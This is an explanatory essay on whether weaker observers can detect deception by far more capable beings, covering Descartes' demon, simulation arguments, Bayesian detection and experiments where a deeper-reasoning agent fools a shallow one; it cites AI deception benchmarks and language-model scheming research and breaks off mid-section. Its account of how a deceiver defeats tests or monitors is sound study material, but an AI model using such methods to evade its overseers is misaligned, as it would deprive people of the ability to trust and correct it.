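# Whether limited observers can detect deception by far more capable beings, and how claims about hidden creators can be checked

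## What does it take to detect deception by a far more capable being?

Detecting deception by a more capable being is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It arises whenever one mind has to judge the honesty of another that knows more, reasons better, or controls what the first mind sees. Philosophers have mostly studied extreme cases, such as a god whose word people cannot check or a demon that feeds them illusions. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied less extreme versions with exact rules, and researchers have run a few experiments, mostly with AI systems, in which weaker judges try to catch stronger deceivers.

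The observer is the party that has to judge whether it is being deceived. The capability gap is how far the deceiver exceeds the observer in knowledge, reasoning, computing power or control over the evidence. Judging is hardest when the deceiver would be a hidden creator, a being that supposedly made the observer or its world and that the observer cannot directly observe.

### What counts as deception

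The dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon points out that it would count a white object under red light as deceiving us, along with a friend who passes on a mistake in good faith. The traditional definition adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief intentionally and know or believe that it is false. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* gives a rough version of much the same definition. Deliberately sustaining a false belief that someone would otherwise have dropped also counts as deception.

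A person can lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive someone without lying. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about the hiding place. In an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow, Pavel says truthfully that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim accuses him of saying so to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk. If Trofim had believed that, Pavel would have deceived him with a true statement. An observer can therefore check every sentence, find them all true, and still be deceived.

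Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires giving the victim evidence for the false belief. Suppose Andrew operates on Ben's brain, and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. Mahon argued in 2007 that this is not deception because Andrew gave Ben no evidence, whereas convincing him with a bogus book would be. Carson allowed a wider definition. Reviewing Carson's book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon partly changed his view and granted that operating on a sleeper's brain should at least be a candidate for deception. The wider definition is more useful when the deceiver may be able to rewrite memories, because such a being could produce the same false belief without forging documents.

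Keeping someone ignorant is different from giving her a false belief. If you hide a page of the newspaper from a housemate, she never learns of a distant earthquake, but she has no false belief about it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called this "negative deception". Mahon objects that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing that it is Riga. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon arranges such acts on a scale from candour to lying. Reticence means withholding information that has no bearing on the conversation, and secrecy means withholding information that does. Mahon counts neither as deception. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, also finds a "large and principled break" somewhere between lying and mere non-disclosure.

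The military strategists Bell and Whaley define deception differently, as "the distortion of perceived reality", and count "hiding the true" as one of its two methods, as *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) reports. This definition makes sense for a general, who wants the army to stay hidden whatever the enemy believes. It makes less sense for an observer judging a superior being, because any being that knows more than we do and does not tell us everything would be a deceiver by definition, before anyone had examined its honesty.

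Only some concealment counts as deception under the narrower definition. Someone who locks a drawer conceals its contents without deceiving anyone, but someone who hides them under a false bottom also deceives, because they mean a searcher to think the drawer is empty. (Mahon would reserve the word "concealment" for the false bottom.) Silence can also deceive, though these cases are harder to judge. Carson's example is a tax adviser who says nothing about a legitimate exemption, so that her client believes there is no further way to save. Mahon doubts that a duty to speak is enough to prove an intention to deceive, and the same doubt applies to silent creators. A creator that never announces itself leaves its creatures ignorant, but it deceives them only if it intends its silence to produce or preserve a false belief.

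An observer must also distinguish deception from honest error. According to the logical analysis in *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a hearer who calls a false statement deceptive must believe that the speaker thinks it is false. The statement alone can't show this. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, relies instead on a full record of what the agent did. It counts a report to the user as deceptive if the report materially misleads, given that record. It does not count honest uncertainty, or an error that came from a corrupted tool the agent had no reason to distrust. It makes no claim about the agent's inner intentions. An observer facing a far more capable being rarely has such a record, and so has to work out what the being knows as well as whether its statements are true.

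### Four advantages a deceiver may have

"More capable" covers several different advantages, and ordinary life has cases of each without the others.

One advantage a deceiver can have is knowledge. The seller of a used car knows from driving it that the engine stalls in wet weather, and the buyer does not. The seller may still be worse than the buyer at arithmetic and at reading faces.

Another is deeper modelling of other minds. Two poker players each see their own cards and the same table, so neither knows more about the deal. One wins because she better predicts how her opponent will interpret a large bet and what he thinks she wants him to believe. Psychologists call the number of these nested beliefs that a mind can represent its depth of mentalising.

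A difference in computing power can prevent one side from checking a claim even when both sides have the same information. For example, a lender and a borrower read the same forty-page loan agreement, and both can see every figure. The lender's software has calculated what the loan would cost under hundreds of possible paths of interest rates. The borrower, with a pencil and one evening, cannot do that, and has to accept or reject the claim that this is the cheapest offer without checking it.

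Finally, a deceiver may control the evidence the observer sees. For example, an assistant might open a company director's post and pass on only some of it. The director may know the business better, calculate faster and judge people more shrewdly, but she learns only of the complaints the assistant passes on. A stronger form of this control extends to the observer's own memory and reasoning. A host has a little of it when he keeps refilling a guest's glass before they discuss money.

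*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, lists the ability to represent what others believe among the requirements for strategic deception. A being that deceives strategically therefore needs at least some skill at modelling minds, whatever its other abilities.

The right defence depends on which advantage the deceiver has. A mechanic can supply the knowledge the car buyer lacks. The borrower would benefit from more time, or from having the lender show its working. These would not help the director, who needs a letter to reach her by another route. No outside help is certain to work for an observer whose reasoning the deceiver controls, because the observer has to use that same reasoning to judge the help.

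Hidden creators differ on these points. God, in the classical conception, is the all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good maker of everything else. A lesser maker shaped this world or human beings but is not supreme, and may have a maker of its own. The malicious demon René Descartes imagined uses all its power to deceive its victim. Simulators, on the simulation hypothesis, run our world as a computation. God would have every advantage. Simulators might be no cleverer than we are, and might know less than we do about daily life inside the simulation, yet still control all the evidence we receive.

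### Four things "detecting deception" can mean

Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who claims to work for her bank. The caller reports a suspicious payment, adds that the bank has blocked her card, and asks her to move her savings to a safe account. The customer might do any of the following:

- notice that something is wrong, because banks do not usually hurry people;
- catch a particular lie, by trying the supposedly blocked card and finding that it works;
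- verify a claim, by opening her own banking app and finding the suspicious payment there;
- identify who is speaking, by hanging up and ringing the number printed on her card.

She cannot tell from her unease which sentence to disbelieve, and the unease may be misplaced, since honest bank staff can sound odd too. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes the general point about evaluating AI systems that any behaviour is exactly what some agent with nothing to hide would produce, so oddness is evidence of concealment only given some assumption about how honest agents behave. People have many such assumptions about bank clerks, but they have no sample of honest gods to compare a suspect one with.

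The working card shows that one statement was false, but the caller may have misread her screen rather than lied. The customer still does not know what has happened to her account. Fraudsters can also exploit her attempts to verify the story, since the suspicious payment may be real because the caller made it. Even if the call comes from the bank, the bank may be wrong or trying to sell her something.

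The same gaps exist when a speaker claims to have made the sun. Correctly predicting an eclipse shows only that the speaker can predict an eclipse. Even an observer who somehow established that it made the sun would have learnt nothing yet about whether it tells the truth.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

These tasks seldom end in certainty, so it helps to have a measure of how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Bayes' rule gives one, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% suspicion is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

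odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that a positive result on a yes-or-no test has a ratio equal to the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

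Suppose a lie test flags 80% of lies and 20% of truths. A lie is then 4 times as likely to be flagged as a truth, a ratio of 80/20. An observer who began with a 10% suspicion multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 4 and gets 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Counting cases, as Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* does with sick and healthy patients, gives the same answer. Of 1,000 statements, 100 are lies and 900 are truths. The test flags 80 of the lies and 180 of the truths, and 80 out of 260 is about 31%. A flagged statement is still more likely to be a truth than a lie, because truths are much more common. If the test doesn't flag a statement, the ratio is 20/80, and the suspicion falls from 10% to a little under 3%.

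A second flag from an independent test of the same quality would raise the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But independence is a strong assumption when one deceiver may be shaping the evidence both tests use.

A capable deceiver can also lower the ratio. If it learns to phrase its lies so that the test flags only 20% of them, the same rate as for true statements, the ratio drops to 1 and a flag is no longer evidence either way. If it gets the rate down to 10%, a flag is evidence of honesty. An observer who doesn't know this and keeps multiplying the odds of a lie by 4 after each flag is worse off than one with no test.

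To get the 80% and the 20%, someone must also have tried the test on speakers whose honesty they already knew. The encyclopedia's entry notes that people with very different starting opinions can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data if they share objective facts such as known frequencies. There are no known frequencies for a being unlike any earlier speaker. Believers and sceptics may then disagree about what an honest creator would be likely to do, as well as about how likely an honest creator is in the first place.

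### Undetectable by whom, and with what?

If every piece of evidence an observer can get is exactly as likely with the deception as without it (a likelihood ratio of 1), that observer cannot detect the deception with those means. This is a much weaker claim than saying the deception is undetectable in principle.

Examining something with a better instrument can expose a deception only if the deception left a flaw in it. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a good forged banknote from a real one by eye, but can do so at once with an ultraviolet lamp. If a dishonest printer secretly prints extra notes with the mint's own paper and plates, however, no instrument can expose him by examining the notes, because they have no flaw. Someone might still catch him by counting the paper left in the storeroom.

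Mahran proves two limits for idealised observers. First, if two situations produce the same perceptions in an observer, it must reach the same verdict on both, however well it reasons, though an observer with sharper perception may tell them apart. Second, if one agent reproduces another's behaviour perfectly, no observer can tell the two apart by behaviour alone, however sharp its perception. An observer might still distinguish them using evidence that the imitator does not control.

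A deception is undetectable in principle only if no observer, using any instrument or source, could ever receive evidence for or against it. The fact that human beings have found no trace of a demon or a simulator is far from enough to establish this. To guarantee that its deception was undetectable, a deceiver would have to control every source of evidence for every possible observer, or control how those observers reason about what they find.

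## Could a deception be so complete that nothing would reveal it?

The best-known argument that a deception could be this complete opens Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, in Ian Johnston's translation of 2012). Descartes wanted to find something certain, so he resolved to withhold assent from any opinion he could find a reason to doubt. His senses sometimes mislead him about small or distant things, but that hardly makes him doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe. Dreams give him a stronger reason for doubt, because he has often been convinced of exactly this while lying undressed in bed. He can find no sure sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. Morton and Mylopoulos explain in *Philosophy of Mind* (2019) that any test he might use could itself be part of the dream.

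But the possibility that he is dreaming doesn't give Descartes reason to doubt everything. Painters assemble sirens and satyrs from the limbs of real animals, and he thinks dreams similarly borrow from simpler things such as shape, number and place. Two and three make five whether he is asleep or awake. To doubt even this, he needs a stronger source of error, which he finds in his old belief that an all-powerful God created him. Such a God could have made no earth, sky or shapes, yet made them all appear to exist just as they do now. God could also make him go wrong every time he adds two and three.

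Descartes considers the objection that a good God would not deceive him constantly. He replies that if God's goodness rules out constant error, it should rule out occasional error too, and he certainly makes occasional errors. He adds that denying God's existence doesn't help, because the less power we attribute to whatever produced us, the more likely it is to have left us prone to constant mistakes. He then replaces God with a malicious demon, all-powerful and supremely cunning. Later in the book, he argues that a perfect God cannot be a deceiver.

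Descartes does not think the demon is likely. He says that his old opinions remain "very probable", and that it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. He pretends they are false only because habit keeps pulling him back to them. Since he wants certainty, the bare possibility of a demon is enough to spoil it. An observer who is willing to settle for probabilities needs the argument in another form:

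1. All the observer has to go on is what it perceives, what it remembers perceiving, and what it can work out from these.
2. The demon decides everything the observer perceives, and gives it exactly the perceptions it would have had in an honest world.
3. Any evidence the observer gets is therefore as probable with the demon as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.
4. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, however many observations the observer makes.

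After a lifetime of careful looking, someone who began by giving the demon one chance in a million would still give it the same chance, and someone who began at 50% would still be at 50%. No evidence they could show each other would bring their estimates closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to separate ordinary doubt, which some further discovery could remove, from philosophical doubt, where no available evidence would distinguish the real world from the counterfeit.

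A ratio of 1 also means that no evidence can raise the observer's suspicion. A run of strange coincidences is not evidence for a perfect demon, because it would be equally likely in a world without deception. The argument shows that such a demon would be undetectable, but it gives no reason to think that one exists.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. To keep the ratio at 1, the demon must be able to show the observer anything it likes, know what an honest world would have looked like, and choose to copy it. If it used the same power to fill the streets with elephants, it would soon give itself away.

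### When the deceiver controls reasoning and memory

A demon that controls only the senses leaves the observer able to trust its own reasoning. A God who could make Descartes miscount the sides of a square could corrupt that reasoning too. In the Second Meditation, Descartes also supposes that his "lying memory" presents him with things that never happened. An observer deceived in these ways might remember a hundred careful checks it never made, or notice a contradiction in the demon's story and a moment later feel that it had found the explanation. It couldn't even rely on the argument about ratios, which needs memory to supply the evidence and arithmetic to update the odds.

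Descartes thinks he can be certain that he exists even if a demon is deceiving him, because the demon must have someone to deceive. "I am, I exist" is therefore true whenever he thinks it. He also thinks he cannot be wrong that he seems to see light and hear noise, even if there is no light or noise. *Inferring and Explaining* gives a stubborn sceptic's reply, in which the demon is called Dr. Malgenius. If he can trick us about 2 + 3 = 5, he might also make it seem self-evident that deception requires a victim, when this is really a fallacy. *Inferring and Explaining* agrees with Descartes on this point but calls the result a technical victory at best, since knowing that I exist does not restore my knowledge of mathematics, science or everyday life.

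Descartes may not have thought that certainty guarantees truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* describes a reading on which the knowledge he sought was unshakeable belief, and he conceded that someone could have it and still be, "absolutely speaking", in error.

The sceptic also has a difficulty, because an observer that doubts all of its reasoning has to doubt the reasoning that made it take the demon seriously. Although this doesn't restore its confidence in anything, the observer cannot claim to have shown that its own total corruption is possible, because any such demonstration would rely on the faculties it doubts.

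### Robert Bass's hiders

The victim of Descartes' demon is weak and isolated. The philosopher Robert Bass asks whether a far more capable observer would do any better against a being that simply hides. He calls such a being a hider and defines it as one that can conceal its existence perfectly from every other being.

Bass imagines an observer, Todd, who is ordinary except that he supposedly knows every truth about how things currently are. If a hider is hiding, Todd has missed a fact. If there are no hiders but there could be, Todd may correctly believe that there are none, but only by luck, because everything would look the same to him if one were hiding. Bass relies here on the widely shared view that a lucky guess is not knowledge. If hiders are impossible but Todd doesn't know this, he still isn't omniscient. So Todd can be omniscient only if he knows that hiders are impossible.

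It is hard to see how Todd could know that there are no perfect hiders. Some things are impossible in themselves, like round squares, but Bass finds no contradiction in the idea of a perfect hider. Other things are impossible only because of some further fact. An irresistible force, for example, can't exist in a world that contains an immovable object. A "finder", from which nothing can hide, would make hiders impossible in the same way. But Todd can't establish that there is a finder until he has ruled out hiders, which was his original problem. Nor can he claim simply to see that there are none. People who recognise a friend across the campus by his walk are occasionally wrong, and a faculty that is only generally reliable could be wrong about hiders too.

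God seems better placed than Todd, since God might reason that a hider could exist only if he had created it. But on the orthodox view, no one created God, so he can't assume that nothing else exists uncreated. A proof that there is only one uncreated being would rule out a second, but whoever held the proof would still have to show that they were that being. Bass calls this the identification problem.

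One objection is that Bass demands too much of Todd. Susan can know that it is raining even though she can't rule out that a film studio's special-effects team is fooling her. Perhaps Todd could likewise know that there are no hiders without showing that they are impossible. Bass answers that hiders are a special case because, by his definition, if they are possible at all, no other being can know whether any are hiding.

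A second, more serious objection is that Bass has not shown hiders to be broadly possible, which he accepts. Philosophers call something narrowly possible if, roughly, formal logic yields no contradiction from it, and broadly possible if things really could have been that way. "Water is not H2O" contains no formal contradiction, for example, but many philosophers think that nothing could be water without being H2O. Bass argues that omniscience and hiders can't both be broadly possible, and concedes that we can't show which one is. His case against omniscience therefore rests on the identification problem.

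Human observers don't need to settle whether a deception could be hidden from every possible observer. In a note, Bass describes relative hiders, which no human could detect, although Martians with better faculties might. The Martians could have undetectable neighbours of their own, which only Jupiterians notice, and so on. A being that is merely beyond human detection raises no puzzle about omniscience, so the concession that weakens Bass's argument about God doesn't change our position. We still can't tell whether such beings exist.

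### A deceiver that sometimes slips

Tests can do much more against a deceiver that makes mistakes. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) gives the example of the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, in which a simulation covers only California. A man inside it who tries to drive to Nevada finds the road closed for repair and faint green electronic mountains in the distance.

Suppose an observer gives a 10% probability to living in a world like this, and each trip somewhere new has a 1% chance of exposing the edge. Suppose also that the trips are independent and that an honest world never produces such a sight. A clean trip then has a probability of 0.99 if there is a deceiver and 1 if there isn't, so each one multiplies the odds of deception by 0.99. After 100 clean trips the odds are

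1/9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1/9 × 0.366 ≈ 0.041,

which is a probability of about 3.9%. After 500 clean trips it is about 0.07%. The result depends heavily on how often the deceiver slips:

| Chance of a slip per test | Before any tests | After 100 clean tests | After 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The observer who reaches 0.07% has ruled out only clumsy deceivers. It would do better to split its 10% suspicion at the start, for example giving 9% to a clumsy deceiver that slips in 1% of tests and 1% to a perfect one that never slips. After 500 clean tests, the probability of the clumsy deceiver falls below 0.1%, while that of the perfect one rises slightly, to 1.1%, because it picks up a share of what the clumsy one lost. Further tests will never lower that figure, so "we would have noticed by now" is a good argument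 only against deceivers that would have left something to notice.

The assumption of independence also matters, because five hundred drives down the same road are closer to one test than to five hundred. A deceiver can also improve. Chalmers describes a simulation in which a subject who drives to Nevada would find it there, because the makers build each new place when the subject arrives. They also keep a record of everything they have already settled so that the new parts agree with the old.

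A deceiver can achieve the same thing more easily by controlling the observer's memory. Suppose it slips in 1% of tests but replaces 99 out of every 100 slips with the memory of a clean test. The observer would then remember slips in only 0.01% of tests, and remembering 500 clean tests in a row would lower a 10% suspicion of deception only to about 9.6%.

Under the example's assumptions, a single slip would prove the deception. But real observers misremember and misperceive things, so seeing green mountains would be weaker evidence. If observers in a world without deception had a similar sighting in 0.5% of tests, one sighting would double the odds of deception and raise its probability from 10% to about 18%.

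### Would a total illusion leave our beliefs false?

A deceiver has to produce false beliefs. Some philosophers have argued that a total and permanent illusion would produce surprisingly few of them, so making the deception complete would defeat the deceiver's purpose.

O. K. Bouwsma addresses this question with a story in his essay *Descartes' Evil Genius*, which a blog post called *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes at length. An evil genius first replaces the whole world with paper, but his victim, Tom, notices because he can tell flowers from paper ones. The genius then destroys everything and makes Tom go on seeing, smelling and touching exactly as before. This time Tom notices nothing, which makes the trick pointless, so the genius has to tell him that the flowers are an illusion. The genius has an extra sense, "cerpicio", and by "flowers" he means things that this sense can detect. Tom replies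 that he never meant that by the word, that what he calls flowers are still on the table, and that anyone who wants to deceive people should learn their language first. *Bouwsma* concludes that sceptics rely on a distinction between illusion and reality that we must already be able to make.

The flowers are the easiest case for this argument. Tom also has a girlfriend, Milly, and the genius has destroyed her too. Tom presumably believes that Milly has thoughts of her own and is fond of him. If nobody is there, those beliefs are false, even though Tom can still see and kiss what he calls Milly. When Tom talks about other people's minds, he already means something beyond what he could ever detect.

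Hilary Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) depends on the theory that words refer to things their users are causally connected with in the right way. If a brain has always floated in a vat while a computer feeds it experiences, its word "vat" has no such connection with the vat around it. At most, the word refers to the vats in the brain's computer-generated surroundings, and the brain is not in one of those. Its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false. If we aren't brains in vats, the thought is also false when we have it. So it seems that we can know it to be false without looking at anything.

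According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes a common complaint that, if the argument were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean. He rejects that complaint but has other criticisms. Chalmers avoids the argument by changing the wording. He calls a mind "envatted" if it gets its inputs from a computer simulation of a world and sends its outputs back there. He argues that this term, unlike "brain" or "water", doesn't change its meaning with the speaker's surroundings. An envatted mind could then think "I am envatted" and be right. Putnam may have shown that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false without ruling out the situation it was meant to describe. His argument also doesn't apply to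 a brain put in a vat yesterday, because it learned the word "vat" outside.

Chalmers nevertheless agrees that a mind which has always been envatted has mostly true beliefs, and he argues for this without relying on a theory of reference. He breaks the hypothesis that we have always lived in a simulation into three parts:

- computation underlies physics;
- our minds lie outside physical space and interact with it;
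- beings outside physical space created it.

None of these claims would mean that tables don't exist. If computation underlies physics, tables are made of particles that are made of bits, which is no more reason to deny that tables exist than quantum mechanics was. Descartes believed something like the claim about minds, and many religious people believe something like the claim about creation, but neither belief implies that hands or furniture don't exist. If the individual claims don't undermine our everyday beliefs, the combination doesn't either.

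An obvious objection is that a simulated table is only a simulation. Chalmers answers that a simulation detailed enough to track every particle has a causal structure rich enough to underlie real physics, and that it doesn't matter what the computation runs on or why someone built it. An opponent could still hold that the right causal structure isn't enough to make our beliefs true. Their truth might also require, for instance, that objects stand in real spatial relations, which simulated objects don't. Chalmers replies that physicists already consider theories in which space emerges from something nonspatial, and would not conclude from such a theory that space doesn't exist.

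In his view, if Descartes' demon models an entire world to decide what to show its victim, that world, including its tables, exists in the demon's mind. If the demon models only the victim's immediate surroundings, only those exist. He finds only one clear case in which nearly all our beliefs about the external world would be false, a world where our experiences have no cause and are orderly by coincidence.

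A deceiver can achieve more than this by starting the simulation recently. In one of Chalmers' examples, someone put him into a simulation yesterday, and he now seems to fly to Las Vegas and visit a casino. He learned the name "Las Vegas" outside the simulation, so he still uses it to mean the real city, and his belief that he is there is false. If the deceiver had instead only just created him, with memories already in place, his beliefs about the present would mostly be true and his beliefs about the past mostly false. In both cases he would have many false beliefs and possibly no evidence against them.

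Chalmers' argument also protects beliefs about tables much better than beliefs about who made them. He grants that creators might secretly control much of what happens, that reality might be much larger than its inhabitants think, and that some of their apparent friends might have no minds. A hidden creator could have reasons to lie about these things. If it told its creatures that it had made everything and never interfered, knowing that their tables were real would not help them test either claim.

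In his later book *Reality+*, Chalmers still holds that virtual reality is genuine reality. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, leaves that question aside and argues that we should not take seriously the possibility that we are in a simulation now. He disputes how plausible the hypothesis is to begin with, which the ratio-of-1 argument does not settle.

### Is the ordinary world a better explanation?

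If the evidence fits the ordinary world and the demon equally well, perhaps we can choose between them by asking which explains it better. Jonathan Vogel, a leading defender of this reply, set it out in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). Hasan develops it for vision in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (2018). He assumes that a hypothesis is more probable if it better explains the total evidence, and argues that objects in space explain the spatial content of what we see better than the traditional sceptical hypotheses do.

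When someone walks round a table, its outline changes smoothly, a chair behind it disappears and then reappears, and her hand meets the edge where she saw it. A solid table in space explains all of this. A demon deceiving her has to decide what to show her from every angle and make what she feels match what she sees. It might work this out from a model of a table in space, but then the demon explanation contains most of the ordinary explanation and adds a demon. Without a model, the demon needs a separate rule for each agreement between the senses.

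Both hypotheses predict the same experiences, so any advantage has to come from their prior probabilities, and it might come from how specific the demon has to be. "Some demon is deceiving me" covers demons with every possible aim, and few of them would choose to copy an honest world. If only one in a thousand would, and the rest would show something plainly different, ordinary experience counts against demons in general by a factor of a thousand. The sceptic can avoid this by specifying a demon that copies an honest world, but that particular demon has a much smaller prior probability than demons in general.

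Some rival hypotheses still look as simple as the ordinary view of the world, such as the hypothesis that God or a computer causes all our experiences. Chalmers thinks his own argument helps here, because it implies that these simple rivals would leave most of our beliefs true. The rivals that would make many of our beliefs false are more complicated, because they need one explanation for the present and another for the past, or one for things nearby and another for things far away.

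Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, objects to the whole explanatory approach, although he is not a sceptic. He argues that the sceptic misleads us into treating perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation, and that these beliefs have a perceptual justification of their own, which sceptical hypotheses should not put in doubt. The explanatory reply also can't answer an older kind of doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Humean sceptic denies that we can know anything by non-deductive inference, which includes inference to the best explanation.

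An actual deceiver poses a more serious difficulty, because it can try to make the false explanation the one the observer finds simplest. An embezzler who forges a set of accounts makes sure that they balance, so the simplest explanation is the false one, that the accounts are honest. Simplicity is a good guide when nobody has arranged the evidence to exploit it, so an observer needs some reason to think such interference unlikely before the explanatory reply can reassure it.

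### Knowing without ruling the demon out

The sceptic's conclusion that we know almost nothing also depends on a principle philosophers call closure. If you know one thing, and know that it implies another, you are in a position to know the other. Having hands implies that you are not a handless victim of the demon. The sceptic says you can't know that you are not such a victim, and concludes that you don't know you have hands.

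Externalists about knowledge hold that whether a belief counts as knowledge can depend on facts the believer can't check, such as whether a reliable process produced it. On this view, a woman with good eyesight in a world without demons knows there is a table in front of her without first having to prove that her eyes work. Her twin in a world where a demon arranges everything may have the same experiences but not know that there is a table in front of her.

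Some externalists give up closure and say that the woman knows she has hands but doesn't know that she isn't the demon's handless victim. *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism* says this way of saving everyday knowledge has a serious drawback, because closure seems so well motivated. Other externalists keep closure and say that, if there is no demon, the woman also knows she isn't its handless victim.

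That option creates a problem for Bass. He grants that Susan can know it is raining even though she can't rule out the special-effects team. If closure holds, she is also in a position to know that no such team is faking the rain. It is then less obvious why Todd couldn't know that there are no hiders, provided there are none and his belief isn't accidental. Bass says in a note that he doubts anyone could find a reliable but inconclusive way of determining that hiders are impossible. This seems a fair reply, because people have often been right about rain and confirmed it afterwards, while nobody has a record of correctly telling a world without hiders from one where they are hiding.

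Under externalism, the observer can conclude only that she knows a great deal if there is no demon. She can't use this to find out whether there is a demon, and her twin in the demon's world could draw the same conclusion with the same confidence. Similarly, someone listening to a being that claims to be her honest creator has to decide whether to believe it, and learning that she will have knowledge if the being is reliable doesn't help her decide.

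## Can an observer notice a deceiver whose reasoning it cannot follow?

A deceiver does not need to control all the evidence if it can predict how an observer will interpret it. Penalty kicks in football illustrate this. The simplest penalty taker shoots wherever he last scored, without considering the goalkeeper. A goalkeeper who thinks one step further looks for the taker's habit and dives to that side. A taker who thinks another step ahead knows that goalkeepers study his habits, so he shoots left in three minor matches and right in the final. A goalkeeper who thinks further still expects this and dives right.

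These players differ in their depth of mentalising. On the scale used in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), their depths would be −1, 0, 1 and 2. A player at depth −1 treats other people's actions as part of its environment, much like the weather. A player at any greater depth models others as one level shallower than itself.

The goalkeeper at depth 0 can learn a lot about takers with habits. His list of possible takers might include those who favour the left, those who alternate and those who shoot at random. As he watches more penalties, he can use Bayes' rule to shift probability among these kinds, but he can't shift any to the taker who is deceiving him, because that kind isn't on his list. More evidence may only make him more confident in the wrong kind.

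To add that taker to his list, the goalkeeper would have to represent what the taker thinks about him, including the list itself and how he uses it. His reasoning would have to contain a complete model of itself. Alon and colleagues build on a mathematical framework by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), beliefs about other agents' beliefs can nest to any depth, but they are practical to compute only if the number of layers is finite. As defined in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), an agent at level *l* considers states of the physical world combined with models of the other agent at level *l* − 1, so it cannot include a model at its own level or above.

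Some gaps would remain even without a limit on the layers. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler describe a belief that Ann cannot have about Bob, which is that he assumes "Ann believes that my assumption is wrong." If she believes his assumption is wrong, then in her view it is correct, so she shouldn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then in her view it is incorrect, so she should. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that any belief model of a certain kind must have a "hole" like this.

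A mind with a fixed depth of reasoning can't correctly model a deeper one, almost by definition. But real minds may not have a fixed depth. A goalkeeper may start thinking a layer deeper after a penalty taker has fooled him, for example. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told people they would be playing a human, then had them play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three computer opponents of increasing depth. Judging by a statistical model of their choices, people adapted well to the shallowest opponent, partly to the next, and not to the deepest. The language model GPT-5 adapted to all three. People's scores fell only modestly as their opponents got deeper. Those whom the statistical model rated as the deepest reasoners also formed better-than-chance beliefs about how deep each opponent was. Some people may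 therefore sense that an opponent is sophisticated without knowing how to respond.

### A sender that pretends to be random

Alon and colleagues ask whether a shallow player can notice a deeper one without understanding it. Their players are computer programs whose "beliefs" are probabilities they calculate. They extend the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a model of an agent that plans while uncertain about the world and about other agents, and mark their addition with the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ).

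The main test of the idea is an ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If not, neither gets anything.

The receiver has depth 0 and expects one of three kinds of sender, all at depth −1. One kind makes offers at random. The other two value a deal at the share they keep minus a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, so the 0.5 sender gains from a deal only if it keeps more than half. These threshold senders start with an offer close to 0. They offer more after a rejection, but never more than the receiver has already accepted.

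The receiver can usually tell these senders apart within a few rounds. It rejects low offers from a threshold sender to get higher ones. Alon and colleagues count this as deception, since it gives the sender a false belief that benefits the receiver. The receiver accepts any offer from a random sender, because rejecting one achieves nothing.

The deceiver is a depth-1 sender that can simulate the receiver, and its threshold is also 0.1 or 0.5. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and stops rejecting offers, and the deceiver then cuts them sharply. On average, the deceiver keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold is 0.5. The receiver keeps believing that the sender is random through all 12 rounds.

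The low offers don't correct this belief because a random sender makes all 11 possible offers with equal probability, so twelve low offers are as likely to come from it as any other particular sequence of twelve. Similarly, twenty heads in a row are as likely from a fair coin as any other particular sequence of twenty flips, but someone who saw them would still suspect the coin. The receiver can't form a similar suspicion because it only compares the senders on its list with each other and never tests whether any of them fits the offers well.

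### Checking for a bad fit

Alon and colleagues compare the receiver to an ant colony with a parasite in it. The parasite looks like an ant but eats when it should be working, and the guards could notice this without knowing anything about parasites. Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks of this kind, which it runs throughout the game.
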